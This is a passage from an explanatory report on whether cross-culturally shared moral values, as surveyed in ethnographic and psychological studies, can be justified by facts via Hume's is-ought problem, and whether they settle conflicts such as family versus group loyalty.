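# Whether shared human moral values can be derived from facts, and whether they settle conflicts between goals

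## The question and the terms it needs

People in very different societies count many of the same things as morally good, such as helping relatives, returning favours and leaving other people's property alone. Philosophers have argued for centuries about how far this agreement reaches and what, if anything, it proves. John Locke wrote in 1690 that almost every rule of virtue is slighted and condemned by some whole society. David Hume, in 1751, listed truth, justice, courage and friendship among the qualities esteemed in all nations and all ages. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) treat these views as opposite ends of the dispute, and they side with Hume on the basis of their own survey of ethnographic records from sixty societies.

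In 1947, while the United Nations was debating universal human rights, the American Anthropological Association declared that moral values are relative to cultures and that there is no way to show that one culture's values are better than another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) notes that social scientists did not always separate the claim that people in different places value different things from the claim that nobody could ever justify one set of values over another. Fieldwork can test the first claim, but the second is a much bolder, philosophical thesis.

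People who are impressed by moral agreement run things together too, and usually more of them. At least four claims need separating:

1. Human beings share moral values.
2. Facts about human psychology and the world can justify those values.
3. The shared values contain a determinate hierarchy, which is an ordering or a set of weights that says, for every conflict between values, which option is right or that the options are equally right.
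4. Some procedure can combine the hierarchies of many people without oppressing any of them.

Someone who accepts all four claims has something like a method for answering ethical questions. They would find out what everybody values, use that to determine which values take priority over others, and let a vote, or an AI system trained on human judgments, apply the result. The method depends on all four claims, and a person can consistently believe any of them without believing the next.

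### The hiring case

An official has to choose between two applicants for a post in her town's administration. Her brother, who is out of work, would do the job adequately, but a stranger would do it better. Everyone in the town agrees that helping family and serving the group are both good. Nobody lies about the qualifications or pays a bribe.

Whom should she hire? The agreement gives her a reason on each side and then stops. Write *f* for how much the help to her brother counts and *g* for how much the better service to the town counts. Everybody agrees that *f* and *g* are both greater than zero. The brother should get the job if *f* is larger, the stranger if *g* is larger, and either will do if they are equal. But knowing that two numbers are positive does not tell anyone which is bigger. (Even the notation may assume too much. Some philosophers think that values like these have no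 common scale, in which case the two options could be incomparable: neither is better, and they are not equally good either.)

Readers who live under laws against nepotism may find the answer obvious. If so, they are adding something to the two values that the town agrees on, perhaps a special rule for public offices, or a conviction, which may well be correct, that the group outweighs the family there.

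The conflict is realistic. Curry and his co-authors sorted passages from ethnographies using a codebook that gives examples of each value. The examples for family include "helping a brother" and preferential treatment for relatives. Those for fairness include the impartial division of what a group has earned together, as opposed to favouritism. A coder who read about this official could plausibly mark her conduct as good under one value and bad under the other.

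David Wong, a philosopher who comments on the paper in the same journal issue, gives much older examples. He recalls Antigone, who in Greek tragedy owes her brother a burial that the king has forbidden. He also cites two opposite answers to much the same conflict from within the Confucian tradition. Confucius said that a son should not report his father to the authorities for stealing a sheep, but the later Confucian Xunzi said that a son should follow righteousness rather than his father when the two conflict.

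### Values, goals and intuitions

In this report, a value is something that a person or culture counts as morally good, and a goal is an outcome that someone is trying to bring about. Curry and colleagues make a similar distinction in passing, between the outcomes people pursue and the criteria they use to judge others' behaviour. The official has two goals, to see her brother employed and to have a well-run office, and in this case she can fully achieve only one of them.

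Goals can conflict even when values do not. Suppose the official had two unemployed brothers and no other applicants. The same value, helping family, would lie behind the goal of hiring either brother, so learning that family comes before everything else would not help her choose between them. Even a complete ranking of values would therefore not settle every conflict between goals unless it also included a way to compare larger and smaller amounts of the same value. People can also share a goal without sharing the value behind it. A neighbour who wants the stranger to get the post may care about the town, or may just owe the stranger a favour.

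A shared value is one that people in nearly all the cultures studied count as morally good, whatever weight they give it. A value's weight is how much it counts against another value when the two conflict. Two people can share the value of helping family but give it very different weights. One might help a brother only if nobody loses anything by it, while the other would ruin a town to help his.

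A moral intuition is a judgment of right or wrong that comes to mind without conscious reasoning. *Intuitive ethics* (Haidt and Joseph, 2004) describes moral intuitions as feelings of approval or disapproval that pop into awareness when people see or hear what somebody did, or consider what to do themselves. A townsman who winces on hearing that the official hired her brother may also wince if told instead that she turned her brother away when he had no work. Unlike the values he holds all the time, the intuition is a momentary reaction, and any reasons he gives for it may come afterwards. Haidt and Joseph also think that cultures build quite different moralities on intuitions that all humans are prepared to have. If they are right, people could share the intuitions without sharing everything their cultures have built on them.

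Barrett (2026), in *Morality*, distinguishes between a descriptive use of the word, which refers to what people judge to be good or bad, and a normative use, which refers to what actually is good or bad. "Everyone in the town thinks helping family is good" is a descriptive claim, which we could check by interviewing the residents. "Helping family is good" is a normative claim.

Descriptive and normative claims are easy to confuse because they use the same words. In Quartz's *The seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity*, Oliver Curry sums up his findings by saying that everyone everywhere "shares a common moral code" and that all agree that cooperating and promoting the common good is the right thing to do. The second statement is descriptive because it reports what people agree on. If "all agree" were removed, it would become a normative claim, which a survey cannot establish without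 a bridge principle, a further premise that links facts to morals, such as "what everyone values is good".

### Agreement on the list, the order and the verdict

The people in the official's town agree on the list of values. They might also agree on how to rank them, or on the verdict in this case, but agreeing on the list doesn't guarantee either.

People can list the same moral values but mean different things by them. Warriors and pacifists may both list courage while having very different actions in mind. Haidt and Joseph similarly distinguish loyalty to friends, which has to do with returning what others give, from loyalty to a chief, which has to do with rank. Before concluding that two cultures share the same values, one would want to know that they mean roughly the same things by them.

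Suppose two of the official's colleagues also agree on the order, both placing family above the group. They can still disagree about who should get the post. They may differ over the facts, if one thinks the stranger is far more able than the brother and the other sees little difference. Or they may mean different things by "above". If family has lexical priority, any help to a brother outweighs every benefit to the town, so the brother gets the job however gifted the stranger is. If family only has greater weight, the stranger can get the job if the gap in ability is large enough. In the earlier notation, ranking family above the group does not by itself make *f* larger than *g*, because the size of what is at stake on each side also matters.

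Different circumstances can also lead to different verdicts. Two towns might hold identical values with identical weights, but in one a man without a job goes hungry, while in the other he receives a benefit and suffers only boredom. Helping the brother does more good in the hungry town, so its people could reasonably favour him while people in the other town favour the stranger. Critics of relativism often say that apparent moral disagreements between cultures arise this way.

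Agreement on the verdict is weak evidence of agreement on the order. One colleague puts the group first and wants the stranger for the town's sake. Another puts family first but also wants the stranger, because she expects the whole town to resent the brother and make his life miserable. They will vote together this time but may well split on the next case.

Other researchers have drawn similar distinctions. In the supplement to their paper, Curry and colleagues write that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in a well-known survey, asked how far the content, structure and priority of values are universal. Content corresponds to the list and priority to the order. Wong, in his own philosophical work, describes moralities that share values such as individual rights and social utility but rank them differently, so they have the same list but a different order.

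The word convergence covers any agreement in moral judgment, whether people have already reached it or would be expected to reach it under better conditions, such as knowing more. The term leaves open what people agree on, so anyone who predicts that humanity will converge should specify it.

### How the four claims come apart

People could share values that nothing justifies. Error theorists hold this kind of view. *Moral Realism* (2005), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes them as thinking that moral claims purport to report facts but that none of the claims is true. An error theorist can accept every finding about what the world's cultures have in common and treat it as a fact about human beings, much like the fact that many people believe in astrology.

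Facts might justify the shared values without giving them a determinate hierarchy, which would settle every conflict between them. Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas, argued that there are objective values, some of them universal, and that many of them conflict and have no common measure. His examples include justice and mercy, and liberty and equality. On a view like his, the official's family and her town both have a real claim on her, and there may be no further fact about which claim is stronger. The hierarchy could also be partial. Probably everyone in the town would agree that she should miss a routine council meeting if her brother were bleeding to death. That settles one conflict between family and group, but not the one over the post.

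Now suppose that everyone in the town has a complete personal ranking. Seven in ten put family first and three in ten put the group first. The town needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's rankings into one collective choice, and it uses a simple majority vote. Family wins, so officials now hire their relatives whenever they can. Nearly all the officials come from a few large families, and people with no relative in office never get a post again. If that burden on them is serious and unjustified, the town has what political theorists call the tyranny of the majority, even though every person's ranking is complete.

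A hierarchy contained in the shared values themselves would be the same for everybody, and if everybody could also see what it was, there would be nothing to combine. But if a correct order exists and most of the town has it wrong, the people who have it right will still lose the vote.

The later claims do not depend on the earlier ones either. The town might agree to fill such posts by lottery among adequate candidates, and everyone might find this tolerable, even if nobody has worked out whether family or group really comes first.

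### Realists, relativists and constructivists

Philosophers disagree about what would make any moral claim true, and their answers change what the four claims mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy minimally defines moral realism as the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some of them are true. Some relativists and constructivists could accept this view. The narrower definition in the encyclopedia's *Moral Disagreement* is more useful here because it adds that moral truths are independent of human practices and thinking.

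Descriptive relativism is the view that moral disagreements between societies are deep, widespread and more significant than the agreements. Metaethical relativism is the view that the truth or justification of a moral judgment is relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of a group. From here on, "relativism" alone means the metaethical form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) defines constructivism as the view that normative truths, if there are any, depend on what rational agents would accept if they were choosing in certain specified conditions.

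A realist would say that the shared values and any order among them are correct only if they match moral facts that hold regardless of what people think. On this view, whether a way of combining rankings is oppressive is also a matter of fact.

A relativist can accept that people share all the values anthropologists find, but holds that justification, hierarchy and even the line between a fair burden and an oppressive one are always relative to some group's moral standards.

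A constructivist would start from the values people actually share, then ask which values rational agents would accept under the right conditions, how they would agree to order those values, and how they would agree to combine rankings.

These descriptions are rough, and some real positions don't fit neatly under one of them. Wong calls himself a relativist, yet he thinks that human nature limits which moralities can be true, so several may be true that prioritize much the same values differently. Constructivists also differ among themselves. Schwartz and Velasco (2019) start from the philosopher Sharon Street's version, in which a normative claim is true if it follows from the practical point of view. If the official and the stranger have different practical points of view, it could be true from hers that she should hire her brother and true from his that she should not.

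## What moral values people across cultures share

Much of the evidence for a shared list of values comes from tests of one theory, morality as cooperation. Curry and colleagues describe morality as a collection of biological and cultural solutions to the recurring problems of cooperation in social life. They take the term "cooperation" from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what the others do, and use it for any dealing in which everyone involved can benefit. Earlier theories of this kind mostly dealt with helping relatives and trading favours. Curry and colleagues think there are many more problems of cooperation, and therefore many more moral values.

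### Seven problems of cooperation

Natural selection can favor helping relatives because they carry copies of the same genes. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that a gene for helping can spread when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is how closely the two are related, *b* is what the recipient gains and *c* is what the helper loses. For full siblings *r* is one half, so a gene for helping a brother can spread if he gains more than twice what the helper loses. We would expect a species with this history to value family.

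People who gain by acting together face a different problem. Hunters driving game have to agree on one plan, and almost any plan will work if they all keep to it. The theory derives loyalty to the group and its conventions from problems like this. When people trade favours, someone may accept help and never return it. People can protect themselves by helping only those who help in return, and the theory derives the value of reciprocity from this strategy. In this theory, reciprocity includes revenge as well as gratitude.

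The remaining four values concern disputes over food, land or mates. A fight may injure both sides, so both do better if they show how strong they are and the weaker one gives way. Showing strength is valued as bravery, and giving way as respect. The rivals could instead divide what they both want, equally if they are equally powerful, which is fairness. Or they could leave it with whoever already had it, which is respect for property.

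The theory predicts that people in every culture will regard all seven kinds of behaviour as morally good. A culture that regarded one of them as bad would count against the theory, unless the behaviour prevented a larger gain from cooperation, as when thieves loyally help one another rob a bank.

### Sixty societies

Curry and colleagues looked for such a culture in the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies, which are anthropologists' descriptions of particular societies. They used the archive's standard sample of sixty societies from around the world. Each society has at least 1,200 pages of description, and at least one trained ethnographer lived there for more than a year and had a working knowledge of the language. They found 3,460 paragraphs on moral matters. Two of the researchers read them all and marked every place where people regarded one of the seven behaviours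 as good or bad. A third reader, who did not know what the theory predicted, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs they had found relevant, and the three discussed their differences until they agreed.

Of the 962 observations, 961 were favourable. The exception comes from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired a man for stealing openly because it showed that other people's aggression did not intimidate him. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk describe respect for property as good.

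| Kind of cooperation | Value | Favourable observations | Societies, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising prior possession | Property | 218 | 54 (90%) |
| Helping kin | Family | 214 | 47 (78%) |
| Coordinating for mutual benefit | Group loyalty | 127 | 44 (73%) |
| Exchanging favours | Reciprocity | 151 | 43 (72%) |
| Giving way in a contest | Respect | 133 | 35 (58%) |
| Showing strength in a contest | Bravery | 101 | 32 (53%) |
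| Dividing a disputed resource | Fairness | 17 | 9 (15%) |

The last column depends on what ethnographers wrote down, so it is not the share of societies that hold each value. The ethnographers were not surveying morals, and one who spent two years studying irrigation may never have written about courage. The readers tended to find more of the seven values in societies on which the archive holds more paragraphs (the correlation was 0.43). They found only one value each for the Somali and the Khasi, which surely reflects what was written about these societies more than what their people value.

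Fairness was also at a disadvantage because the two authors counted only passages in which dividing something settled or prevented a dispute. They left out general praise for sharing because they often could not tell whether people were sharing with relatives, friends or anyone at all. The third reader had at first counted such praise, so agreement on fairness before the discussion was very poor, with a kappa of 0.14 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), compared with 0.75 for property.

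Thin records also limit what the favourable cases can prove. If 28 percent of the world's societies did not regard fairness as good, a random sample of nine societies would still miss all of them about one time in twenty. For property, with a sample of 54 societies, the chance of missing them all would be the same if their share were about 5 percent. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger in both cases because neighbouring societies influence each other. The record contains no society that condemns fairness, but losing a few more pages of it would leave almost no evidence about fairness.

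### Counting words in 256 societies

Because reading by hand is slow, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, used a computer to count words, and so added 196 societies to the original sixty. They listed words and phrases for each value and for its opposite, asked colleagues for more, and expanded the lists with WordNet, a database of related English words. They then removed mistakes, such as terms for male genitalia that WordNet had linked to "member". The final list for family has 276 entries, including "clan" and "nanna", and the list for unfairness has 35, including "cronyism". They scored 9,653 paragraphs that the archive classifies under ethics. A paragraph's score for a value is the percentage of its words that appear on that value's list.

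To check the method, they used the scores to predict the earlier hand coding of 2,436 paragraphs from the original sixty societies. The predictions were right about 80 percent of the time, but that figure overstates how well the method worked. Human readers had found family values in 138 of the paragraphs. The model flagged 579, of which only 110 were among those 138. Because family values were absent from 94 percent of the paragraphs, always predicting "absent" would have been right more often. Agreement beyond chance, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.08 for fairness to 0.25 for family.

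The errors look worse for whole societies, since one false positive is enough to count a society as holding a value. The model found fairness in 58 percent of the original 60 societies, while the readers had found it in 15 percent. In the 196 new societies, it found fairness in 43 percent and family in 78 percent. Alfano and colleagues argue that the model probably overcounts values by about the same amount in both groups, so the values should be about as common in the new societies as in the old. That is plausible because the scores themselves hardly differ between the groups, but Alfano and colleagues did not code the new societies by hand to check.

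Word counts also cannot distinguish praise from blame, so "helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad" get the same score. Alfano and colleagues think this is probably not a major problem, because 99.9 percent of the earlier observations were favourable. Even so, almost all the evidence of approval still comes from the sixty societies. The larger study mainly adds that ethnographers elsewhere also mention family, loyalty and property when they write about ethics.

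Alfano and colleagues read some of the paragraphs themselves and found a few apparent exceptions. Bedouin took pride in stealing an enemy's cattle, and among the Pashtun a child who stole successfully was credited with self-reliance. Alfano and colleagues interpret such cases as conflicts between values, in which bravery outweighs respect for property, and this seems right for theft. The !Kung San of southern Africa are harder to explain that way. According to one ethnographer, they attach no value to fighting, have no ideal of brave, aggressive masculinity, and admire healers. Perhaps they admire less violent forms of courage, such as bearing pain or taking risks to help others, which the 2019 codebook also counts as bravery.

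Malik, Youk and colleagues (2025) later built a successor to this dictionary from crowd-sourced annotations and compared it with dictionaries based on a rival theory. Their test material includes news reports, journal entries and presidential speeches. These texts are useful for improving the tool, but they cannot replace records of small societies.

### Moral foundations theory

The rival theory, moral foundations theory, grew out of Haidt and Joseph's work on intuitions. In its familiar form, it proposes five universal concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024, *Decoding morality across cultures*). Psychologists measure them with a questionnaire.

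Atari and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, revised the questionnaire to cover six foundations. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, which describes the people psychologists usually study.) They wrote new questions, gave them to 840 people in the United States and India, and used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions people tend to answer alike. The theory now divides fairness into equality and proportionality (giving people what their contributions deserve). *Separate and unequal*, a 2026 study of how people judge one another's morals, lists the current foundations as care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The project came to cover 25 populations, and according to Kara-Yakoubian, the foundations varied across cultures.

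Curry and colleagues object that this theory has no place for family, reciprocity, bravery or property. They also think care is too general, because it combines kinds of helping that have different origins, and that purity has no clear connection with cooperation. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, a 2021 review, contains the criticism that Curry's own theory, morality as cooperation, neglects the role of disgust in moral reactions.

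Some of the difference between the lists comes from the methods. Researchers cannot use a questionnaire to find a value it has no questions about, and Curry and his co-authors point out that the original questionnaire had none on reciprocity. Factor analysis also depends on people giving different answers. If everyone were equally convinced that people should help their relatives, no family factor would appear. Researchers can still find a value that nobody disputes by reading ethnographies.

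Someone who only wants to know whether there is a shared list could combine the two lists, which already overlap on loyalty, respect for authority and fairness. The evidence for property does not count against purity. The dispute matters more to someone who wants to know what morality is, and more data may not settle that question. *Questioning origins*, a 2025 paper on the evolution of morality, argues that theorists who decide which emotions are moral are already making ethical assumptions. Leaving purity off the list because it does not help people cooperate looks like the same kind of decision.

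### Sex, funerals and cows

Paul Bloom, a psychologist who commented on the 2019 paper, argues that morality covers much more than cooperation. He doubts that people in any culture are indifferent to what happens to a loved one's corpse, or to infidelity, masturbation and bestiality. He finds it implausible that people outraged at a man caught having sex with a pig are upset about his failings as a cooperator.

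Curry and colleagues reply that an unburied corpse is a danger to public health and that much of sexual morality concerns cooperation over sex. Couples cooperate to raise children, infidelity breaks an agreement between them, and luring away somebody's partner resembles theft. These explanations are reasonable but limited. Curry and colleagues also say that people look down on men who masturbate or have sex with animals because such behaviour suggests they cannot attract a mate, which is much less plausible. And public health does not explain why mourners would object to an insult to a body that could not infect anyone.

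Bloom also asks what would falsify the theory. Two other commentators, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, cite the Indian prohibition on killing cows as a moral rule that has nothing to do with cooperation. Curry and his co-authors suggest that people may regard the cow as a member of the family. If the theory can explain this prohibition as a family value, it is hard to think of a moral rule that would count against it. Curry and his co-authors do concede that sexual morality is poorly understood and that the theory may not explain every moral phenomenon.

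Bloom's examples show at most that the list of seven values is too short, so they don't cast doubt on the seven themselves. He also mentions utilitarian friends who give kinship no special moral weight, and anarchists who reject deference to superiors. Curry and colleagues call such people outliers. That is fair for a claim about cultures, but it means a value can be shared across cultures without being held by everyone.

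### Outsiders' reports and broad categories

More seriously, most of the evidence for the list comes from outsiders. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a 2023 study of beliefs about supernatural punishment, mentions several biases in databases built from ethnographies, including systematic gaps in the data, an unrepresentative choice of societies and outdated coding schemes. Ethnographers can also disagree. In the paragraphs that Alfano and colleagues examined, one wrote that the Navajo insist on the repayment of every debt, while another wrote that they regard help as free and recognise no moral obligation to return it. The archive also sorts its material by society, so it cannot show whether women, the poor or ethnic minorities held the same values as everyone else.

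The coding rules may have made this worse. If an ethnographer merely mentioned "property rights", Curry and colleagues recorded that people in that society thought respecting property was good, even though the phrase might have been the ethnographer's own.

They answer that patchy records should make the values look rarer than they are. This addresses gaps in the records, but not the possibility that ethnographers read their own morality into what they saw. The lack of counterexamples is more reassuring. Anthropologists have good reason to report surprising customs, and one who found a people that thought it wicked to help a brother would have become famous for it. Mistakes and projection probably inflated some of the counts, but it is hard to see how they could have hidden many societies like that.

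The categories are also very broad. Reciprocity includes seeking revenge for an injury and forgiving people who apologise, so a culture of blood feuds and a culture of forgiveness could both count as sharing it. Curry and colleagues cite an older dataset in which only 48 of 80 cultures prescribe revenge. They found considerable variation in who could own what, and in some places people could own other people. They accept that narrower categories would have produced lower figures.

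A shared belief in fairness also hides disagreements about what is fair. Smith and Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other to earn a sum of money. Both players believed in fairness, but the one who had done more thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to the work, and the one who had done less thought it fairer to divide it equally.

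Alfano and colleagues reply to this sort of objection that morality as cooperation is a theory about what moral rules do. They compare local rules to the many kinds of eating utensil that serve the same purpose. This is a good defence of the theory, but anyone hoping to use the shared values to decide what to do will need to know more than that everybody has some rule about injuries.

### Whom the values cover

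The 2019 codebook describes respect for property partly as not stealing, "from your group at least". The qualification matters because two peoples can both condemn theft and still steal from each other.

For *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (2015), Fessler, Barrett and colleagues interviewed 237 adults in five small-scale societies in South America and the Pacific region, a village in Ukraine and two cities in California. Each person heard seven short stories, each about a clear wrong such as stealing a stranger's money, cheating in a market or beating one's wife. About 95 percent of the ratings were "bad" or "extremely bad". This is more direct evidence of agreement than an ethnographer's report, although the researchers chose acts they expected people to condemn.

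The interviewers then asked how bad the same act would be if a local authority had said it was not bad, if it had happened long ago, or if it had happened far away in another society. In all seven societies, people judged the act less bad when it happened long ago or far away. An authority's approval had the same effect in four societies, with weaker trends in that direction in the other three. Fessler and colleagues call this pattern moral parochialism. It goes against an influential view in psychology that adults think of moral rules as binding on everyone, everywhere, whatever the authorities say.

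The parochialism was never complete, since people generally still thought remote wrongs were bad, just not as bad. Some may have been guessing what people in the distant place or time would have thought. Fessler and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they note that people tend to imagine the past as more moral than the present, which should have made old wrongs look worse. The samples were small, at about 34 people per society, and repeating a question with one detail changed might itself encourage people to change their answers.

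A much larger study looked at behaviour. *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) had 18,411 people play a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by being selfish but both do better if neither is. Each player received 10 units, chose how many to give to a partner, and kept the rest. The partner received double the amount given. Two players who gave everything would therefore finish with 20 units each, and two who gave nothing would finish with 10 each. But each unit given left the giver one unit worse off, whatever the partner did.

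People made twelve such choices with partners from their own country, from another country or of unknown nationality. In all 42 nations they gave more to compatriots, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. It was small, averaging about a fifth of a standard deviation, and varied far more between individuals than between nations. Romano and colleagues found that people were favouring compatriots, not trying to disadvantage foreigners, though they admit that the game is not an ideal test of whether people wish to harm outsiders. They also note that earlier research in less industrialized societies found larger differences between groups in how much people favour their own.

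A game like this shows what people do, not what they think is right, and some players may have felt guilty about giving less to foreigners. Most also played for imaginary money, although real payments made no detectable difference in the three countries where the researchers tried them. Still, the two studies together suggest that people in very different places apply their shared values more strongly, or more willingly, to those close to them.

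### What exactly is shared

In nearly all the cultures studied, people think better of an act if it helps relatives, serves the group, repays what others have done, shows courage, respects superiors, divides a disputed thing fairly or leaves property with its owner. The evidence is strongest for property and family and weakest for fairness. Each value counts as good *other things being equal*, meaning that people would think better of an act that had it than of an otherwise identical act that didn't.

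Besides the case of the Chuuk thief, Curry and colleagues found 18 examples in which two of the seven values conflicted, nine of them between family and group, as in the hiring case. In these examples, the ethnographers described a conflict between values without calling one good and the other bad. The readers recorded only whether people approved of a value, not how strongly they held it, but they had the impression that societies ranked the values differently.

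## Whether moral conclusions can follow from facts about people and the world

Suppose anthropologists filled every gap in their records and found that all human beings, without exception, value helping their families. It would be tempting to conclude that helping one's family is good. Written out in full, the argument looks like this:

1. All human beings value helping their families.
2. What all human beings value is good.
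3. So helping one's family is good.

Anyone who accepts premises 1 and 2 has to accept 3. Fieldwork could establish premise 1 but not premise 2, the bridge principle, which is a normative claim.

All the moral content of the conclusion comes from the bridge principle. If we replaced it with "What all human beings value is a leftover of evolution that nobody should trust", the same fieldwork would give us a reason to distrust family feeling. Discovering that everyone accepts the bridge principle would not help either, because getting from "everyone accepts it" to "it is true" requires another principle of the same kind, which anyone who doubted the first would also doubt.

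The principle may also lead to conclusions its supporters would reject. In all seven societies that Fessler and his colleagues studied, people judged a theft or a beating less bad if it happened far away. If everybody judged this way, a person who relies on universal agreement to endorse helping family would seem to have to accept that distant beatings really matter less. Most people would balk at this, which suggests that they use some other standard to decide which universal opinions to accept.

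Agreement might still be evidence that a value is correct, just as agreement among witnesses is evidence but not proof. This differs from the argument above, which is meant to prove its conclusion.

### What Hume noticed

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume complained that the moral writers of his time began with God or observations about human life, then suddenly began using "ought" instead of "is" in every sentence. Since "ought" expresses a new relation, he wanted them to explain how it could be "a deduction from others, which are entirely different from it". Philosophers now use the name Hume's law for the thesis that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is".

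In *Hume on Is and Ought*, Charles Pigden reads the passage as a point about logic. His reading is narrower than the common one, which is that facts and values belong to separate realms. Logicians of Hume's time believed that the conclusion of a valid argument contains only what is already in the premises. If so, an "ought" that is missing from the premises cannot appear in the conclusion.

Logic alone is a demanding standard, though, because some good inferences don't meet it. "Fritz is a bachelor, so Fritz has no wife" is a good inference because of what "bachelor" means. Its logical form isn't enough to make it good, since "Obama is a Democrat, so Obama has no trousers" has the same form. Adding the premise "No bachelor has a wife" makes the inference about Fritz logically valid. Pigden calls a premise like this, which is true by definition, an analytic bridge principle.

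Hume's law has a weaker version, that moral conclusions never follow from non-moral premises by logic alone, and a stronger one, that they don't follow even with the help of definitions. Pigden believes that Hume accepted only the weaker version, because Hume himself defined virtue as whatever quality gives a spectator a pleasing feeling of approval. Hume then used facts about how well-informed and impartial spectators feel about promises to argue that people have a duty to keep them.

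Hume's definition resembles "what all human beings value is good", but it replaces all human beings with suitably qualified spectators. Pigden rejects it as a definition because an informed and impartial person could conceivably approve of something that is not a virtue. This leaves open whether it is true for some other reason, a question that belongs with the theories that define values by idealised judgment.

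### Tea, New Zealanders and hedgehogs

In 1960, the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior published an apparent disproof of even the weaker version. His example starts from the fact that tea-drinking is common in England. It follows that *either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot*, because an "either … or" sentence is true whenever one of its halves is true.

Prior starts with the fact that tea-drinking is common in England and infers that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. If this longer sentence is a moral claim, he has derived a moral conclusion from a fact. If it isn't, we can use it as a non-moral premise and add another, that tea-drinking is *not* common in England. Together they entail that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, which is certainly a moral claim. Either way, a moral conclusion seems to follow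 from non-moral premises.

Nobody could use Prior's argument to find out what they ought to do. Someone who thinks that tea-drinking is rare in England would have no reason to believe the "either … or" sentence unless they already believed its claim about New Zealanders. But a useless argument can still be valid, so defenders of Hume's law had to find a version of the law that Prior's example does not refute.

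Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, noticed that the moral words in Prior's first conclusion don't affect whether the inference is valid. If we replace "ought to be shot" with "are hedgehogs", it is still valid. He proved that whenever an expression appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in the premises, we can replace it throughout the conclusion with any other expression of the same grammatical type, and the argument will still be valid.

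To prove this, suppose that replacing *F* with *G* in the conclusion made a valid argument invalid. Then some interpretation of the words would make the premises true and the new conclusion false. Now reinterpret *F* to mean what *G* means. The premises are still true, because *F* does not occur in them, but the original conclusion is now false. So the original argument was not valid, which contradicts what we supposed.

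Prior's second argument is no exception, because one of its premises contains an "ought". The result also applies to the argument about families. If "all human beings value helping their families" logically entailed "helping one's family is good", it would also entail "helping one's family is illegal".

Pigden's proof covers only non-logical words, such as "hedgehog", which excludes words like "not" and "all". Some logicians treat "ought" as a logical word and have built systems of deontic logic, which give rules for reasoning about what is obligatory and permitted. Pigden replies that there is no deontic logic, but few logicians would go that far. In 1997, Gerhard Schurz proved another version of Hume's law that allows for deontic logic.

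### Russell's barrier

The latest full treatment is Gillian Russell's *Barriers to Entailment* (2023). Her *How to Prove Hume's Law* presents a shorter version of the approach. It starts with a set of possible worlds, or ways things could be, one of which is the actual world and some of which are ideal. "People ought to keep their promises" is true if people keep their promises in every ideal world.

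Russell defines a sentence as normative if changing which worlds count as ideal, and nothing else, can turn it from true to false. Such a change could do this to "All New Zealanders ought to be shot", but not to "Tea-drinking is common in England". The definition depends on when a sentence is true, so it does not require a list of moral words.

Her theorem is that a normative conclusion follows from non-normative premises only if the truth of the premises guarantees the conclusion whichever worlds count as ideal. If the premises are true but some other choice of ideal worlds would make the conclusion false, the premises stay true under that choice, because their truth doesn't depend on which worlds count as ideal. The premises can then be true while the conclusion is false, so the argument is invalid.

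Prior's first argument falls under the exception. If tea-drinking is common in England, the "either … or" sentence is true whichever worlds are ideal. The premises of his second argument are normative when taken together, so that argument does not start from facts alone.

The exception in Russell's version of Hume's law also allows a more useful kind of argument, in which facts rule out duties. Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can". If they are right, the fact that nobody can do something implies that nobody has a duty to do it. In Russell's terms, if there is no possible world where people do it, there is no ideal world where they do it either.

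Russell proves similar barriers for other kinds of claims. For example, claims about the past do not entail claims about the future, and claims about particular things do not entail claims about everything. These results make Hume's law more secure but less distinctive. Pigden (2025), reviewing *Barriers to Entailment*, points out that nobody considers predictions less than factual just because we cannot deduce them from the past, so Hume's law does not support the idea that moral claims are not factual. He had already argued in *On the Triviality of Hume's Law* (2010) that the law neither refutes naturalism, the view that moral facts are a kind of natural fact, nor supports non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgments express attitudes and not beliefs.

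Proofs of this kind also depend on how they classify sentences. In *Model Theory, Hume's Dictum, and the Priority of Ethical Theory*, Woods and Maguire argue that this classification is not neutral, discussing earlier proofs by Daniel Singer and by Russell and Greg Restall. Suppose it were true by definition that promises create obligations. Then no possible case would combine a promise with moral standards that impose no duty to keep it, so whether "Smith promised to pay" is true would depend partly on the standards. Singer's method would therefore classify the sentence as ethical, although it looks like an ordinary report of what Smith said. Singer's barrier would survive, but only by using "ethical" in a strange way. Russell recognises a similar risk in her own approach, since changing the logic can change which sentences count as normative and may produce an implausible classification.

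Barry Maguire's *Grounding the Autonomy of Ethics* makes a more radical criticism. Maguire thinks the gap moral philosophers care about is metaphysical rather than logical. They want to know whether non-ethical facts alone are ever enough to make an ethical fact obtain, and a proof about which sentences entail which does not answer that question.

The logical results still matter to anyone who hopes to derive ethics from a survey of human values, because they show that the argument about families needs its second premise or something like it. They leave open whether that premise is true and what sort of truth it would be.

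### Whether "good" could mean "what everyone values"

One way to defend the second premise is to make it true by definition. If "good" meant "valued by all human beings", then anything all human beings valued would be good, just as any bachelor is unmarried.

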